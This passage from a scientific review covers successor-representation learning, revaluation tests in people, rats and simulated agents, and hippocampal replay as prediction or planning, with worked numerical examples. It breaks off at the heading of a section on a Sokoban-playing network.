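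In reward revaluation, the experimenter swaps the two rewards and shows the learner only the ends of the sequences, 3→5 and 4→6. A learner with stored values updates only the values of states 3 and 4, so it still picks start 1. A learner with a successor representation (SR) applies the new rewards to the same expected visits. It values start 1 at 0.81 and start 2 at 8.1, so it immediately switches to start 2.

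In transition revaluation, the rewards stay in place but 3 and 4 swap successors, so 3 now leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5. Again the learner sees only these last steps. It corrects the SR's rows for 3 and 4, but the row for 1 still predicts picture 5. The learner therefore still values start 1 at 8.1, although its true value is now 0.81, and chooses wrongly. Detour tests apply the same idea to a maze by blocking a familiar route with a barrier.

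A test of policy revaluation needs a choice partway along the route. Suppose picture 4 offers two options, picture 6 and a new picture 7, which at first brings no reward. With practice the learner always picks 6, and the entry for 7 in the SR's row for picture 2 falls to zero. The experimenter then shows 7 on its own with a reward of 20. Starting at 2 and picking 7 is now worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, but the learner multiplies the 20 by zero and keeps starting at 1. Recomputing the SR from a correct one-step model would not help, because the learner would still assume that it picks 6 at picture 4.

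The table gives the values that four kinds of learner assign to starts 1 and 2 after each change. The values from search are correct.

| Learner | Rewards swapped | Successors swapped | New reward at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | 8.1 and 0.81 | 8.1 and 0.81 | 8.1 and 0.81 |
| Stored SR | 0.81 and 8.1 | 8.1 and 0.81 | 8.1 and 0.81 |
| SR recomputed from a one-step model | 0.81 and 8.1 | 0.81 and 8.1 | 8.1 and 0.81 |
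| Search | 0.81 and 8.1 | 0.81 and 8.1 | 8.1 and 16.2 |

In sequences this short, one step of lookahead can make up for outdated predictions. After the successors change places, a learner with a stored SR could look one step ahead from 1 to 3, whose row is already correct, and get the right value of 0.81. One step of lookahead would also correct for outdated stored values after the reward swap. A test can rule this out only if the change is further from the choice. Russek and colleagues simulated an agent with stored values and one step of lookahead in a larger maze, and it could not use what it had learned about a distant reward.

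### What people do

Momennejad and colleagues (2017) gave people a task of this kind, which Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024) describe in detail in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*. Participants saw two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a reward. They then saw only the second half of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final stimuli swapped, and finally said which starting stimulus they preferred.

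Participants did well above chance after both reward and transition changes, so they were not relying on stored values alone. But they fell well short of perfect, and did slightly better after a reward change than after a transition change. This small difference is the evidence for the successor representation (SR). Someone who searches on 60 per cent of occasions and otherwise uses stored values would adapt 60 per cent of the time after either change. If they used an SR instead of stored values, they would adapt every time after a reward change, but still only 60 per cent of the time after a transition change. Momennejad and colleagues therefore proposed that people mix an SR with model-based choice. This mixture does not explain people's mistakes after reward changes, which may have come from forgetting or from some use of stored values.

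A person who always searches could show the same difference if they learn about transitions more slowly than about rewards, a possibility Momennejad and colleagues considered. Suppose that, after a few showings, this person gives the transitions from 3 to 6 and from 4 to 5 only a 40 per cent chance each. Start 1 then seems worth 0.81 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1) = 5.2 and start 2 only 3.7, so the person chooses wrongly despite searching. Policy revaluation can separate the two explanations because it changes a reward but not the transitions. The slow learner should pass it, while someone with an SR of their own habits should fail.

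Giallanza and colleagues offer a different explanation. Their neural network stores each experience as a separate memory, with a context signal that blends recent stimuli. When a stimulus appears, the network retrieves an average of its memories, weighted by how closely each matches the current stimulus and context. In simulations the network reproduced the human pattern, so a slight advantage after reward changes does not show that people store a matrix of expected visits.

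### Repairing the map during a rest

An SR can adapt to transition changes, as people do, if something keeps its matrix up to date, so people's success after such changes is not conclusive evidence of search. Russek and colleagues compared three ways of updating the matrix, using grid mazes modelled on the psychologist Edward Tolman's rat experiments.

The simplest agent learned its SR by temporal differences. It explored an empty maze at random, and the experimenters then placed it repeatedly at a spot with a reward. On its next run from the start, its values favored the shortest path to that spot. For the detour test, the experimenters put a barrier on the path and repeatedly placed the agent beside it until it learned that the way was closed. As in the picture task, this corrected only the SR row for the location next to the change, so the agent still headed for the barrier when it began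 from the start.

An agent that recomputed its SR from a one-step model before every decision passed both tests. Russek and colleagues then designed a policy test that this agent would fail. The agent learned to reach a reward from two starting points, on paths that avoided one corner of the maze. When a larger reward appeared in that corner, the agent still went to the smaller one from one of those starting points, because it computed its SR from its old policy, which avoided the corner.

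The remaining agent, SR-Dyna, updates its SR by replay, and after 10,000 replayed steps it passed the policy test as well. With too little replay, it passed only the reward test, like the simplest agent. These failures result from what the agents store, and no choice of learning rate or discount factor enabled an agent to pass a test it had failed.

A small task may need very little replay. In the six-picture example, suppose the learner has just learned that 3 leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5. While idle, it replays the old steps 1→3 and 2→4 with a learning rate of 0.5. One replay of each moves both rows halfway to their correct values, and both starts are then worth 4.455. After a second replay of each, start 1 is worth 2.6 and start 2 is worth 6.3. The learner now chooses correctly without searching, although it has not seen either start since the change.

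If there is a break between the change and the test, a learner may use replay to repair its successor representation (SR) during the break, so the test may be measuring replay. Russek and colleagues suggest varying the length of the break or filling it with a distracting task, which should harm a learner that depends on replay. Time pressure during the choice should harm a learner that searches, but not one that only looks up a repaired SR.

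### A policy test in 520 drinkers

Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, tested all three kinds of change on 520 people who drink alcohol, half of them at high-risk levels. They suspected that heavy drinkers rely more on an SR, which they regard as a subtle form of habit. In an online task, each participant explored either a virtual apartment to collect cash or a virtual bar to collect drinks.

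Each environment had ten places in five stages, with four routes through them. Participants made 24 learning runs from the start, and had to try each route once in the first four. Another nine runs began at the third stage and introduced the change. On the five test runs, participants started from the beginning and got no feedback. Looking one step ahead from the start would not have reached the change. In a control condition, a new reward did not change the best route, which showed how often people switched routes for no good reason.

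Among the 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment, the odds of switching to the new best route were about 1,200 times as high after a reward change as after a transition change. This figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between people, and a simple ratio of percentages would be far smaller. After a transition change, participants switched no more often than in the control condition. This is what one would expect from an SR, and it suggests that they relied little on search.

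But the same people passed the policy test, doing about as well as after a reward change, even though they had chosen the route in question on only about 1 per cent of learning runs. An SR based on their own habits would have predicted almost no visits to the new reward.

Musial and colleagues suggest that people may instead have used an SR for random behaviour, in which every route is equally likely. In the picture example, this SR predicts 6 and 7 equally often after 4. The value of start 2 is then 0.405 × 1 + 0.405 × 20 = 8.5, just above the 8.1 for start 1, so the SR passes the policy test. It would still fail after a transition change. The four forced runs could have encouraged such a map, but one visit to each route is too few for ordinary temporal-difference learning. Musial and colleagues speculate that people first used a one-step model to work out the map and then stored it to save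 effort.

The slow learner of transitions would produce the same results. On a measure of fit where lower is better, it scored 148 on average in this group, compared with 141 for a random-behaviour SR that kept only the places where rewards had been or might be. Adding some use of stored values improved the SR's score to 129. People also responded faster after transition changes (529 milliseconds) than after reward changes (576) or policy changes (596). Musial and colleagues think this is evidence against search, which takes time. However, someone who had not taken in the change would also answer quickly.

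One proposal for a better test is to give people more practice with the changed transitions. A slow learner would gradually improve, but someone using a successor representation would not, because runs that begin halfway never update the representation's row for the starting state.

Across all 520 participants, the gap between reward and transition changes did not differ between heavy and light drinkers. But the setting did matter, with an odds ratio of 73 in the apartment and 9 in the bar, where people seemed to rely more on stored values. So failing in one setting doesn't show that a person lacks the knowledge or ability to plan in another.

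### Rats and people in changing mazes

Mazes offer many more routes than a sequence of pictures. *Predictive Maps in Rats and Humans for Spatial Navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) used a square arena built from a 10-by-10 grid of removable sections. Taking sections out left gaps to go around, and putting them back opened shortcuts. Nine rats ran in the real maze and 18 people navigated a virtual copy. Both groups had ten trials on each of the same 25 layouts, with 45 seconds per trial to reach a hidden goal that never moved.

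The researchers compared the choices of the rats and people with those of three simulated agents, one using stored values, one using an SR and one using a tree search over a learned model. They made each agent follow the path that a rat or person had taken, and calculated at every step how likely the agent would have been to make the same move. The SR agent matched best on 70 per cent of the human trials and 60 per cent of the rat trials. The agent with stored values matched worst overall.

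When the simulated agents ran freely, the one that used stored values often got stuck near a barrier on its old route. The SR agent made similar errors at first but learned to avoid dead ends within a few trials. The searching agent usually found better routes, and in the first five trials on a new layout it reached the goal more often than either rats or people.

Of these three accounts, the SR fits the behaviour best, but the results do not rule out planning. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead, or remembers the layout imperfectly, might fit better than a full tree search, and people's early routes did resemble the searching agent's in some ways. The animals and agents also kept learning over the ten trials, which means that much of the comparison concerns how they relearned a layout, and only the first trial comes close to a revaluation test. On some first trials, both rats and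 people took nearly the best route, which a stored SR could produce only if old habits happened to suit the new layout.

The search agent also had difficulty when the layout changed, because its model was out of date and it had no stored values to fall back on. A wrong choice after a change may therefore come from a bad model, even in an agent that searches well. A bad model could also explain why rats in earlier experiments, cited by De Cothi and colleagues, needed several attempts before they took the best detour.

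Latent learning experiments are a much older form of reward test. Tolman and others let rats explore a maze without food. When food later appeared, these rats learned the way to it faster than rats new to the maze. Either a one-step model or an SR would explain this, since both can form without rewards.

The two explanations differ on whether it matters how the rats had explored. If a rat has tried every step in the maze, its one-step model should be the same whatever paths it took, but its SR depends on those paths. In an experiment by Karn and Munn, rats whose unrewarded runs had always ended at the future food site later learned faster than rats that had been taken out of the maze at various places.

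Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, reproduced this difference with neural networks that learned successor features. Their agents made 50 unrewarded runs followed by 50 rewarded ones, and the results are averages over 30 simulations. Agents whose early runs had ended at the future goal learned fastest, followed by those that had explored without stopping there, and then by those with no exploration. Dyna-DQN, a comparison agent without an SR, did not show the effect of exploration style.

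This is a promising sign to look for because it depends on past habits, not on getting the right answer. But part of the effect may come from how Menezes and colleagues set up the simulation. To imitate the time rats spend confined at the goal, they replayed an extra step from the goal to itself, but only in conditions where runs ended at a fixed site. The extra step directly increases the expected visits to that site. Without it, the agents failed to learn the task at all.

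### How to test a trained network

Researchers can stop an artificial network from learning before they make the change, but the agents in *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* kept learning throughout. In these agents, one component estimates values and another picks actions, and either can use a successor representation (SR). After an agent had learned where the reward was, the experimenters swapped the locations of the reward and a punishment. An SR in the value component reduced the number of extra steps the agent needed, and an SR in the action component increased it. With an SR in the action component alone, 148 of 500 runs reached the step limit before the agent had found the new reward 20 times. These numbers describe how quickly the agents relearned, and do not show whether their first choice after the change was right.

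Freezing the weights, the connection strengths that training adjusts, removes this problem. Some networks can also carry information forward in their activity, so researchers should reset that activity before each test. The network must then detect the change from its input, such as a puzzle board with a moved wall.

For example, suppose an agent stands between two corridors. The left one reaches the target in four steps and the right one in six, and the agent always goes left. The researchers first record what the frozen agent does from every position, placing it in the right corridor themselves because it never goes there. This gives the transition matrix T for the agent's policy, and from T they can calculate the SR. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the left corridor is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.66 and the right one 0.9⁶ = 0.53.

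The researchers then block the left corridor after its second square and change nothing else. An agent that used the old SR would still go left. An agent that searched would go right at once, because going left, turning back at the barrier and then taking the right corridor would take ten steps and be worth only 0.35. An agent that recomputed its SR with the barrier in place would also go right, so the researchers need a second change to distinguish it from the agent that searched. They can remove the barrier and move the target into a side branch of the right corridor, five steps from the start, that the agent has never entered. Under the old policy, the expected visits to that branch are zero from either side, so an agent that used a stored or recomputed SR would have to guess. An agent that searched would find the branch and give the right corridor a value of 0.59.

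*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) used an SR as a rival in this way. It calculated the SR from the best policy for a maze without obstacles, then tested whether each obstacle's overlap with the places a person would expect to visit predicted which obstacles people noticed. For a trained network, the SR should come from the policy the network follows, which may be far from the best one. An SR for random behaviour should also be included as a rival, because it would assign some visits to the side branch.

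Simulating all the rival algorithms on the exact task before testing the network is also worthwhile. When Musial and colleagues did this, their SR agent showed the expected pattern only if it discounted the future heavily. With weak discounting, it failed even the reward test.

A correct choice is informative only if the changed situation was uncommon in training. If the target moved at random between training boards, the network may have learned a separate habit for each target position, and moving the target again would test those habits. Researchers who have the training boards can count how often the same choice was correct for the same arrangement, and check whether the network does worse as arrangements become rarer. They can also change something that was constant in training, such as by adding a square that the agent can cross in only one direction.

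Unfamiliar changes carry the opposite risk, that a network fails only because it cannot interpret what it sees. In Menezes and colleagues' simulations, agents that received images could make sensible predictions for places they had not seen in training, but agents that received a separate code for each place could not, because a new code does not resemble the old ones. A control board can help if it contains the same new element in a position that does not affect the best route. If the network also fails on that board, its failure on the test board provides little evidence about planning.

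Researchers can test a language model by describing the sequences and the change in the prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023) cites a 2023 study by Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues that evaluated cognitive maps in language models and has "No emergent planning" in its title. Models were much weaker then than in 2026, so that conclusion may no longer hold. A new test should use fresh sequences, because a model may have read about the published ones. Researchers should also separate immediate answers from those that follow written reasoning. When a model writes out the routes and compares them, it is searching in its text, so its answer doesn't show whether its internal activity represented the better route before it wrote the first word.

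## Hippocampal replay as prediction and as planning

A revaluation test shows whether an animal can adapt to a change, but not what its brain represented while it was choosing. Recordings of replay come closer to showing this. A replay event runs through one place after another, usually along a single path, whereas a row of the successor representation (SR) lists all the likely future places at once, in no particular order. A stored SR therefore cannot produce a replay event by itself. But other systems that learn only to predict can, so ordered replay is not yet evidence of planning.

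### Ordered paths from prediction alone

A recurrent network, in which activity at one moment feeds into activity at the next, can learn to predict its own next input. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive sequence learning in the hippocampal formation*, used one as a model of the hippocampus. Its core is

$$h_t=\sigma(Wh_{t-1}+Ux_t),\qquad o_t=\sigma(Vh_t),\qquad \text{error}=\sum_t\lVert o_t-x_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

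Here $x_t$ is the input at step *t*, $h_t$ is the activity of the cells that represent region CA3, $o_t$ is the network's prediction, and σ is a function that shapes the cells' responses. Training adjusts the recurrent connections W so that the prediction at each step matches the next input as closely as possible.

Chen and colleagues trained the network on a simulated rat running round a circular track, and on a second track with the place fields shuffled. When they replaced the input with weak random noise, the network produced one of the two learned sequences. The model has no reward or goal, so this is a rollout without search.

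They also looked for prediction in recordings from mice watching films. CA3 receives input from the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, so its activity should lag behind activity there, but it led by a median of 2 milliseconds. That fits the idea that CA3 predicts its input. However, 2 milliseconds is only about the time a signal takes to pass from one cell to the next, so the result is weak evidence about whole routes.

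A circular track has no forks. At a fork, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. If a rat turns left four times in five, that average is 80% left arm and 20% right arm, which corresponds to no real place. If a network fed such averages back into itself, its predictions would soon be as blurred as a row of the successor representation (SR).

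One solution is a continuous attractor, a network in which cells with neighbouring place fields excite one another while overall inhibition allows only one patch of activity at a time. The patch can move across the map but cannot split, so at a fork it follows only one branch.

Levenstein, Efremov and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps are a data-efficient algorithm for cognitive map formation*, studied when prediction produces this kind of structure. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's interview with Levenstein, *Replaying the past, predicting the future* (2025), describes the set-up. A simulated agent moved through a small world of walls and coloured floor tiles and saw the seven-by-seven square of tiles in front of it. A recurrent network predicted the next view from the current view and action. The network developed place cells but no replay, and the project was stuck until Levenstein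 tried having it predict sequences.

*Sequential predictive learning is a unifying theory for hippocampal representation and replay* (2024) reports that networks generated paths without input only if they had recurrent connections, received information about head direction and predicted several steps ahead. Together, these features promoted a continuous attractor with the shape of the environment. The paths resembled the agent's waking movements and sometimes returned to places it had recently visited, but they also included routes it had not taken. Networks that made their predictions in repeated cycles learned the map quickly, and their activity swept ahead of the moving agent, much as theta sweeps do.

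Sweeps in such networks can favour the rewarded path. In *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks* (Jude and Hennig, 2020), a network learned the structure of a maze purely by predicting what it would sense. On a task that required memory, its activity at decision points then ran forward along the path to the reward.

Levenstein and colleagues could steer their network's imagined paths with a made-up action signal. Another brain region could use such a signal to try out routes, but nothing in the network chooses the signal or compares the resulting paths. Evidence for planning therefore has to come from which paths are replayed, when, and how they relate to what the animal does.

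### Sequences to a remembered goal

Pfeiffer and Foster designed their experiment so that rats often had to find a new way home. They moved the home well each day, and for the first 19 trials of the day the rat never had to return from the same well twice. Each of these trips home was therefore a new combination of start and goal. Even on these trials, they found that replay matched the path the rat was about to take, and matched it better than it matched the path the rat had just taken.

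Sequences that began elsewhere in the arena ended at the home well more often than at any other well. Other places where the rats had spent more time did not show this effect, which is evidence against explaining it by visit counts alone. The direction the rat was facing did not explain the match either.

A successor representation could still favour the home well if its states included the phase of the task, because a rat that has just drunk at a random well usually goes home next. It would not supply the route, but a one-step model could if something else supplied the goal.

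Before the rats went somewhere other than home, replay matched the path to that place and represented the home well less strongly, so it did not simply signal where the milk was. But a rat that had already chosen a destination and then imagined one path to it would produce the same data, so the results don't show that the rat considered a second destination or route. And because the best route in an open arena is a straight line, Pfeiffer and Foster left open whether rats could use such sequences to find the best way around barriers.

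### New barriers and old place fields

Nine years later, *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers* (Widloski and Foster, 2022) added the barriers. The arena was 90 centimetres square and had nine wells, including a home well. Before each session, the researchers placed six transparent barriers in 12 possible slots, which allows 924 layouts, and chose a new home well. Rats went through up to 94 sessions, so their memories included dozens of layouts that conflicted with the current one.

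To test whether replayed paths avoided crossing the barriers, Widloski and Foster cut each path into short steps. A step scored high if it ran alongside a nearby barrier and low if it ran straight at one. They then scored the same paths against the 923 layouts that were not in place. In 27 of 31 sessions with barriers, the real layout scored better than at least 95 per cent of the others. Chance alone would produce one or two such sessions. The effect extended almost 18 centimetres from the barriers and appeared soon after a session began.

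While a rat drank at a random well, replay sequences also tended to end at its goal, the home well, and the rat was more likely to go to that well after a sequence that ended there. As in the open arena, the replayed paths matched the rat's future path better than its past path.

Place fields changed much less. From one session to the next, 58 per cent of comparisons between a cell's firing maps met the criterion for stability, as did 87 per cent of comparisons between the patterns of activity across all cells at a given spot. Replay looked largely the same when Widloski and Foster decoded it with place fields from a neighbouring session, so changes in the fields cannot account for the new routes. This fits the stable fields in Duvelle and colleagues' four-room maze and suggests that the knowledge of the doors missing from those fields might have been in replay.

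Replay may change some place fields. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (2025) analysed recordings from a four-room maze whose doors locked halfway through the experiment, and found new place fields that emerged after replay at a recently locked door.

If the place fields hardly change, the layout may be stored in the connections between cells. Many attractor models set these connections by the straight-line distance between place fields. *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze* (2023) points out that this strongly links two cells whose fields are on opposite sides of a thin wall, so the connections have to reflect the layout instead. In Widloski and Foster's simulation, a network that mixed new connections with remnants of old ones produced mostly correct paths and a few that went through a barrier. The rats'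 replay also occasionally went through barriers.

One analysis by Widloski and Foster suggests that these routes followed from an updated map rather than from a choice by the rats. Only about 6 per cent of the candidate bursts of activity qualified as replay, but they also examined the rest, measuring how long after one place other places tended to appear. The delay rose sooner where a barrier was in the way, and they concluded that most activity during pauses respected the barriers. Because this effect extends so far beyond replay, it looks like a property of the map, and only the preference for the home well suggests a goal.

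The experiment was also not a revaluation test, since the rats had been walking around the barriers themselves. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, which analyses the same recordings, gives about 80 trials for a typical session, so a rat had plenty of opportunity to relearn which place follows which. The results do rule out a successor representation left over from earlier sessions.

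### Replay of old goals

A preference for the home well could also arise because the well had been rewarding for a long time. In most earlier tasks, rats ran to a few fixed reward sites, so a well that had provided rewards in the past was also the one they would visit next. The Simons Foundation's *Hippocampal Replay* (2021) introduces a study by Anna Gillespie and colleagues that separated past reward from the rat's next destination.

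Four rats worked in a maze with eight arms. On each trial, the rat started at a home port, waited up to 20 seconds at one of two central ports, and then chose an arm. Only one arm gave a reward. After that arm had given between 4 and 15 rewards, the reward moved to another arm without warning, and the rat had to search again. The waiting periods gave the rat time to replay its options before every choice.

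The arm that the rat was about to enter appeared in replay less than once per trial on average, and any preference for it was small and varied between rats. It should have featured prominently if replay guided the choice. The previous goal stood out instead, although the rat had mostly stopped visiting it. While the rats were searching, it accounted for about 20 per cent of pre-choice replays of distant places, compared with 12.5 per cent if all eight arms had been equally likely. This preference lasted for two further changes of goal, whereas the rats stopped favouring that arm in their choices within a few trials. They also replayed arms they had not visited for a while more than those they had just visited.

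Gillespie and colleagues found that replay of the old goal made the rat neither more nor less likely to go there. They tested this because a planner might replay an option in order to reject it, and they mention an experiment in which replay of a place linked to something unpleasant came before the animal avoided that place. Failure to replay the correct arm did not explain the rats' mistakes either. Two rats replayed the upcoming arm more often before errors than before correct choices. Statistical models used to predict errors from replay performed at or near chance.

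Gillespie and colleagues concluded that replay preserves memories of important or neglected places and doesn't directly guide the next choice. They suggested that Pfeiffer and Foster's home well dominated replay because it had provided so many rewards. In their own data, replay consistently favored the current goal only after at least five rewards there.

Reward history could explain why replay sequences ended at the home well. It less convincingly explains the trips elsewhere, because replay before those trips matched the path to a place that had no reward history. The tasks also differed. Gillespie's rats knew all eight arms well and only had to remember which one to enter, while Widloski and Foster's rats had to get around new obstacles. Replay could therefore help rats find a route even if it doesn't help them choose a destination.

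An SR of the rat's recent habits fits these results no better. It should give most weight to the arm the rat has been entering, but the rats replayed that arm less than expected while they were searching and continued to replay an arm they had abandoned.

### Paths the rat has just left

The match between replay and future behaviour could also come partly from the fact that neurons respond less after they have recently fired. Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025), in *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, recorded large groups of place cells in freely moving rats and sorted replays by the time since the rat had stopped. For about 3 seconds after the rat stopped, replay avoided the path it had just taken. Successive replays also avoided repeating one another, over a shorter period. Later in the pause, replay of past experience became dominant, which required input from the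 cortex.

Mallory and colleagues reproduced the early avoidance without any evaluation, using a continuous attractor whose cells respond less after they have been active. This fatigue destabilizes the patch of activity and pushes it onto rested cells, which both generates the sequence and steers it away from places the rat has just crossed. *Dynamical modulation of hippocampal replay through firing rate adaptation* (2026) shows that a model of this type, which also evaluates nothing, can produce several kinds of replay, from activity that stays in one place to paths that travel far, when only the strength of the fatigue changes.

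A rat rarely turns straight back, so replay that avoids the past path will match the future path better by default. Pfeiffer and Foster noticed that sequences starting at the home well tended to run away from the rat's previous path. They suggested that this was because going back that way was never correct, but fatigue also explains it, without reference to the task.

The two explanations make different predictions when the rat is about to go back the way it came. Replay should follow the recent path if it is a plan, but avoid that path if the cells that fired along it are tired. Mallory, Widloski and Foster's *Self-avoidance dominates the selection of hippocampal replay*, an earlier version of the work, reports that when past and future paths overlapped, early replays avoided both and went elsewhere. In those first seconds, replay was evidently not showing the route the rat would take.

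Fatigue cannot explain everything, though. Suppose replay could start in any direction except the quarter of the circle that the rat came from. The chance that it would start in the quarter containing the rat's next path would rise only from 25 to 33 per cent. That increase is too small to make sequences end at one particular well, and fatigue does not explain why they bend around barriers. Fatigue probably inflates the match with future behaviour, so studies that compare replay with past and future paths should control for how long the animal has been still.

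### Sweeps that follow the goal

Theta sweeps may be a better place than replay to look for planning, because they occur while the rat is moving and often at the point of choice. In Yu and colleagues' recordings, the sweeps pointed towards the goal whichever way the rat was moving. When the experimenters switched the goal, the sweeps pointed more strongly to the new goal than to the old. Yu and colleagues also analysed Pfeiffer and Foster's recordings and found that sweeps were about twice as strongly aligned with the home well when rats were heading home as when they were foraging.

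Sweeps therefore depend on where the rat intends to go, not just on how it usually moves. An SR that predicted the rat's next positions would point in the direction the rat usually moves from its current position, which in this maze was often not towards the goal.

The maze rarely let the rat go straight to the goal, however, so many sweeps towards it crossed places where the rat could not walk at that moment. The sweeps were also unrelated to the rat's next movement. This is weaker evidence against planning than it seems, because the maze consisted of platforms, and the rat waited on each one for about 10 seconds before the experimenters raised the two neighbouring platforms it could choose from. While it waited, it could know where it wanted to end up but not which steps would be available.

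Yu and colleagues modelled the sweeps with a continuous attractor that received a signal for the direction of the goal. The sweeps pointed to the goal when this signal was present and alternated between left and right when it was absent. The model shows how a goal could steer a predictive map, but the goal comes from outside the model, so something else in the brain would have to choose it, perhaps by comparing alternatives.

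Replay in the same maze also ran towards the goal, in 537 events from five rats, although the rats had not walked those paths directly. Yu and colleagues suggest that repeated sweeps strengthen the connections between cells along the path, which shapes later replay. If so, goal-directed replay could result from many earlier sweeps rather than a new calculation.

### A map of the layout without habits

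A middle position gives replay up-to-date knowledge of the layout but no judgement about routes. Diekmann and Cheng (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, describe such a model. It stores single steps, each with its starting place, action, reward and next place. After it has replayed one step $e_t$, it rates every stored step *e* by

$$R(e\mid e_t)=C(e)\,D(e\mid e_t)\,[1-I(e)]$$

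The strength C(*e*) grows with reward and with how often the agent has experienced the step. The similarity D measures how close the two steps are in the maze. The inhibition I is 1 for steps from a place the model has just replayed and then decays, so the sequence moves on. The model draws the next step at random, favouring steps with high ratings.

Diekmann and Cheng considered using the SR to measure similarity but rejected it because habits distort its distances and the agent has to relearn it when the layout changes. They instead used the default representation, which in their model equals the SR of an agent that moves at random. In the junction maze, the entry from the start to each arm is therefore 0.9² × 0.5 = 0.405, however often the rat turns left.

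Because the random policy never changes, a new barrier has predictable effects on this matrix. Suppose someone closes the right arm. In the transition matrix T, the row for the junction J changes from equal chances of L and R to certainty of L, a difference of δ = +0.5 for L and −0.5 for R. Standard matrix algebra then gives the new default representation without relearning:

$$M'=M+\frac{\gamma\,M_{\cdot J}\,(\delta M)}{1-\gamma\,(\delta M)_J}$$

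Here $M_{\cdot J}$ is the column for J, which holds the expected visits to J from each place. Its entry for the start S is 0.9. δM is +0.5 for L, −0.5 for R and zero for J. From S, the entry for L therefore rises by 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405 to 0.81, and the entry for R falls by the same amount to 0. This single update corrects every row, including those that temporal-difference learning would leave out of date until the rat ran or replayed the route.

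The same mechanism can keep replay from crossing barriers. In the earlier example of four rooms in a ring, the rat moved at random, so those numbers describe a default representation. Locking the door between A and B lowered the entry from 2.37 to 1.20. If the similarity is simply this entry, a step starting in B becomes about half as likely a candidate to follow one starting in A. Replay will tend to go through the other rooms, even though the model doesn't compare routes. This works only if the agent has the new layout. Diekmann and Cheng supplied that information, so their model doesn't explain how a rat learns about a barrier so quickly.

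The other two terms correspond loosely to the remaining findings. Reward increases strength, which could keep an old goal in replay. Inhibition makes a sequence avoid itself, as Mallory and colleagues found. But the model clears its inhibition at the start of each bout of replay, so it does not avoid the path the rat has just walked. Nothing in its ratings favours neglected arms either. In a large, empty grid, the model's paths wandered at random, and the average distance they covered grew roughly with the square root of time, as in recordings of rats after foraging.

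An alternative is that the brain picks the replay that will do most to improve behaviour. This theory comes from Mattar and Daw, and Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, extend it to animals that are unsure about their environment. Each replayed step updates the value of an action, and its priority is

$$\text{priority}=\text{gain}\times\text{need}$$

Gain is how much the update improves the animal's choice at the replayed place. Need is how often the animal can expect to visit that place, with later visits discounted, which is the place's entry in the successor representation (SR).

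Suppose the rat at S knows that L is now empty and has just learned that R is worth 1, but still turns right at J only one time in five. Replaying the step from J to R would make it turn right every time. The value at J would rise from 0.18 to 0.9, a gain of 0.72. The need for J is 0.9, so the priority is 0.72 × 0.9 = 0.648. This equals the rise in value at S, from 0.162 to 0.81. A replay that changed no choice would have a gain of zero.

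On this theory, replay is background planning that lets the animal act later without searching. Antonov and Dayan add that an animal may replay uncertain options because learning about them could lead to more reward later. In one example, an unknown option with an expected reward of 0.50 has higher priority for replay than an option with a known reward of 0.51, since the unknown option might turn out to be much better.

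Diekmann and Cheng object that a brain could hardly calculate the gain from every possible replay without actually making the changes each replay would cause. They also found that their simpler rule often generated the sequences that Mattar and Daw's theory ranks as best, especially early in learning, and that agents using it learned almost as quickly. Replay that looks perfectly chosen to improve behaviour may therefore result only from the frequency of experiences, reward and the layout of the environment.

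### What would require a comparison

The table lists the minimum that could explain each finding. "Updated model" means a one-step model, or a default representation, that includes the current layout.

| Finding | Problem for a stored SR | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Replay follows one ordered path | A row has no order and mixes the options | A rollout from a one-step model |
| Paths link new pairs of start and goal (Pfeiffer and Foster) | A row may favour the goal but gives no route | A rollout steered by a signal for the goal |
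| Paths respect new barriers (Widloski and Foster) | The old matrix predicts old routes | An updated model |
| Old goals and neglected arms appear often (Gillespie and colleagues) | The arms the rat has recently entered should dominate | A memory process that favours rewarded and neglected places |
| Replay avoids the recent path (Mallory and colleagues) | A row has no term for what has just been active | Tired cells in an attractor network |
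| Sweeps point to a new goal after a switch (Yu and colleagues) | Expected visits do not depend on the goal until behaviour changes | A signal for the goal's direction |

None of these findings requires the rat to compare alternatives. *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning* comes closer to showing such a comparison. It reports that replay represented an efficient path before rats began to use it, and that the rats needed such replays for their new behaviour to become stable. This is evidence that replay contributes to learning a better route, but it is equally consistent with background planning and with search at the moment of choice.

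*Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more beneficial. After they saw the result of their choice, replay favoured paths they had recently visited less often. Replay may therefore serve different purposes at different times, which would help to reconcile Pfeiffer and Foster's results with Gillespie's. An updated model does not by itself explain why replay would increase when planning is more beneficial. But a brain could generate more rollouts in such situations without using them to choose, so the increase does not settle whether replay guides the choice.

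A stronger test would give a rat two routes around the barriers to the same goal, one of four steps and one of six. With a discount factor of 0.9, the routes are worth 0.66 and 0.53. Experimenters would then lengthen the shorter route to eight steps, worth 0.43, and let the rat discover the change only at the far end. If replay only reflects the layout, both routes should appear in proportions that depend on the map, and their order should not predict the rat's choice. If the rat searches, both should appear while it is undecided, and the route it settles on should switch when their values do. Interrupting replay after only one route had appeared should then make the rat more likely to choose badly. Experimenters would need to compare this with equally long interruptions at other times, and to wait until the first few seconds of fatigue had passed.

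## Decoded futures in puzzle-playing agents

The Sokoban-playing network allows much more precise tests than the hippocampus does. Researchers can freeze a trained network's learning, rewrite one step of a decoded path and run the same moment again, which they cannot do with a rat.

### The game and the agent

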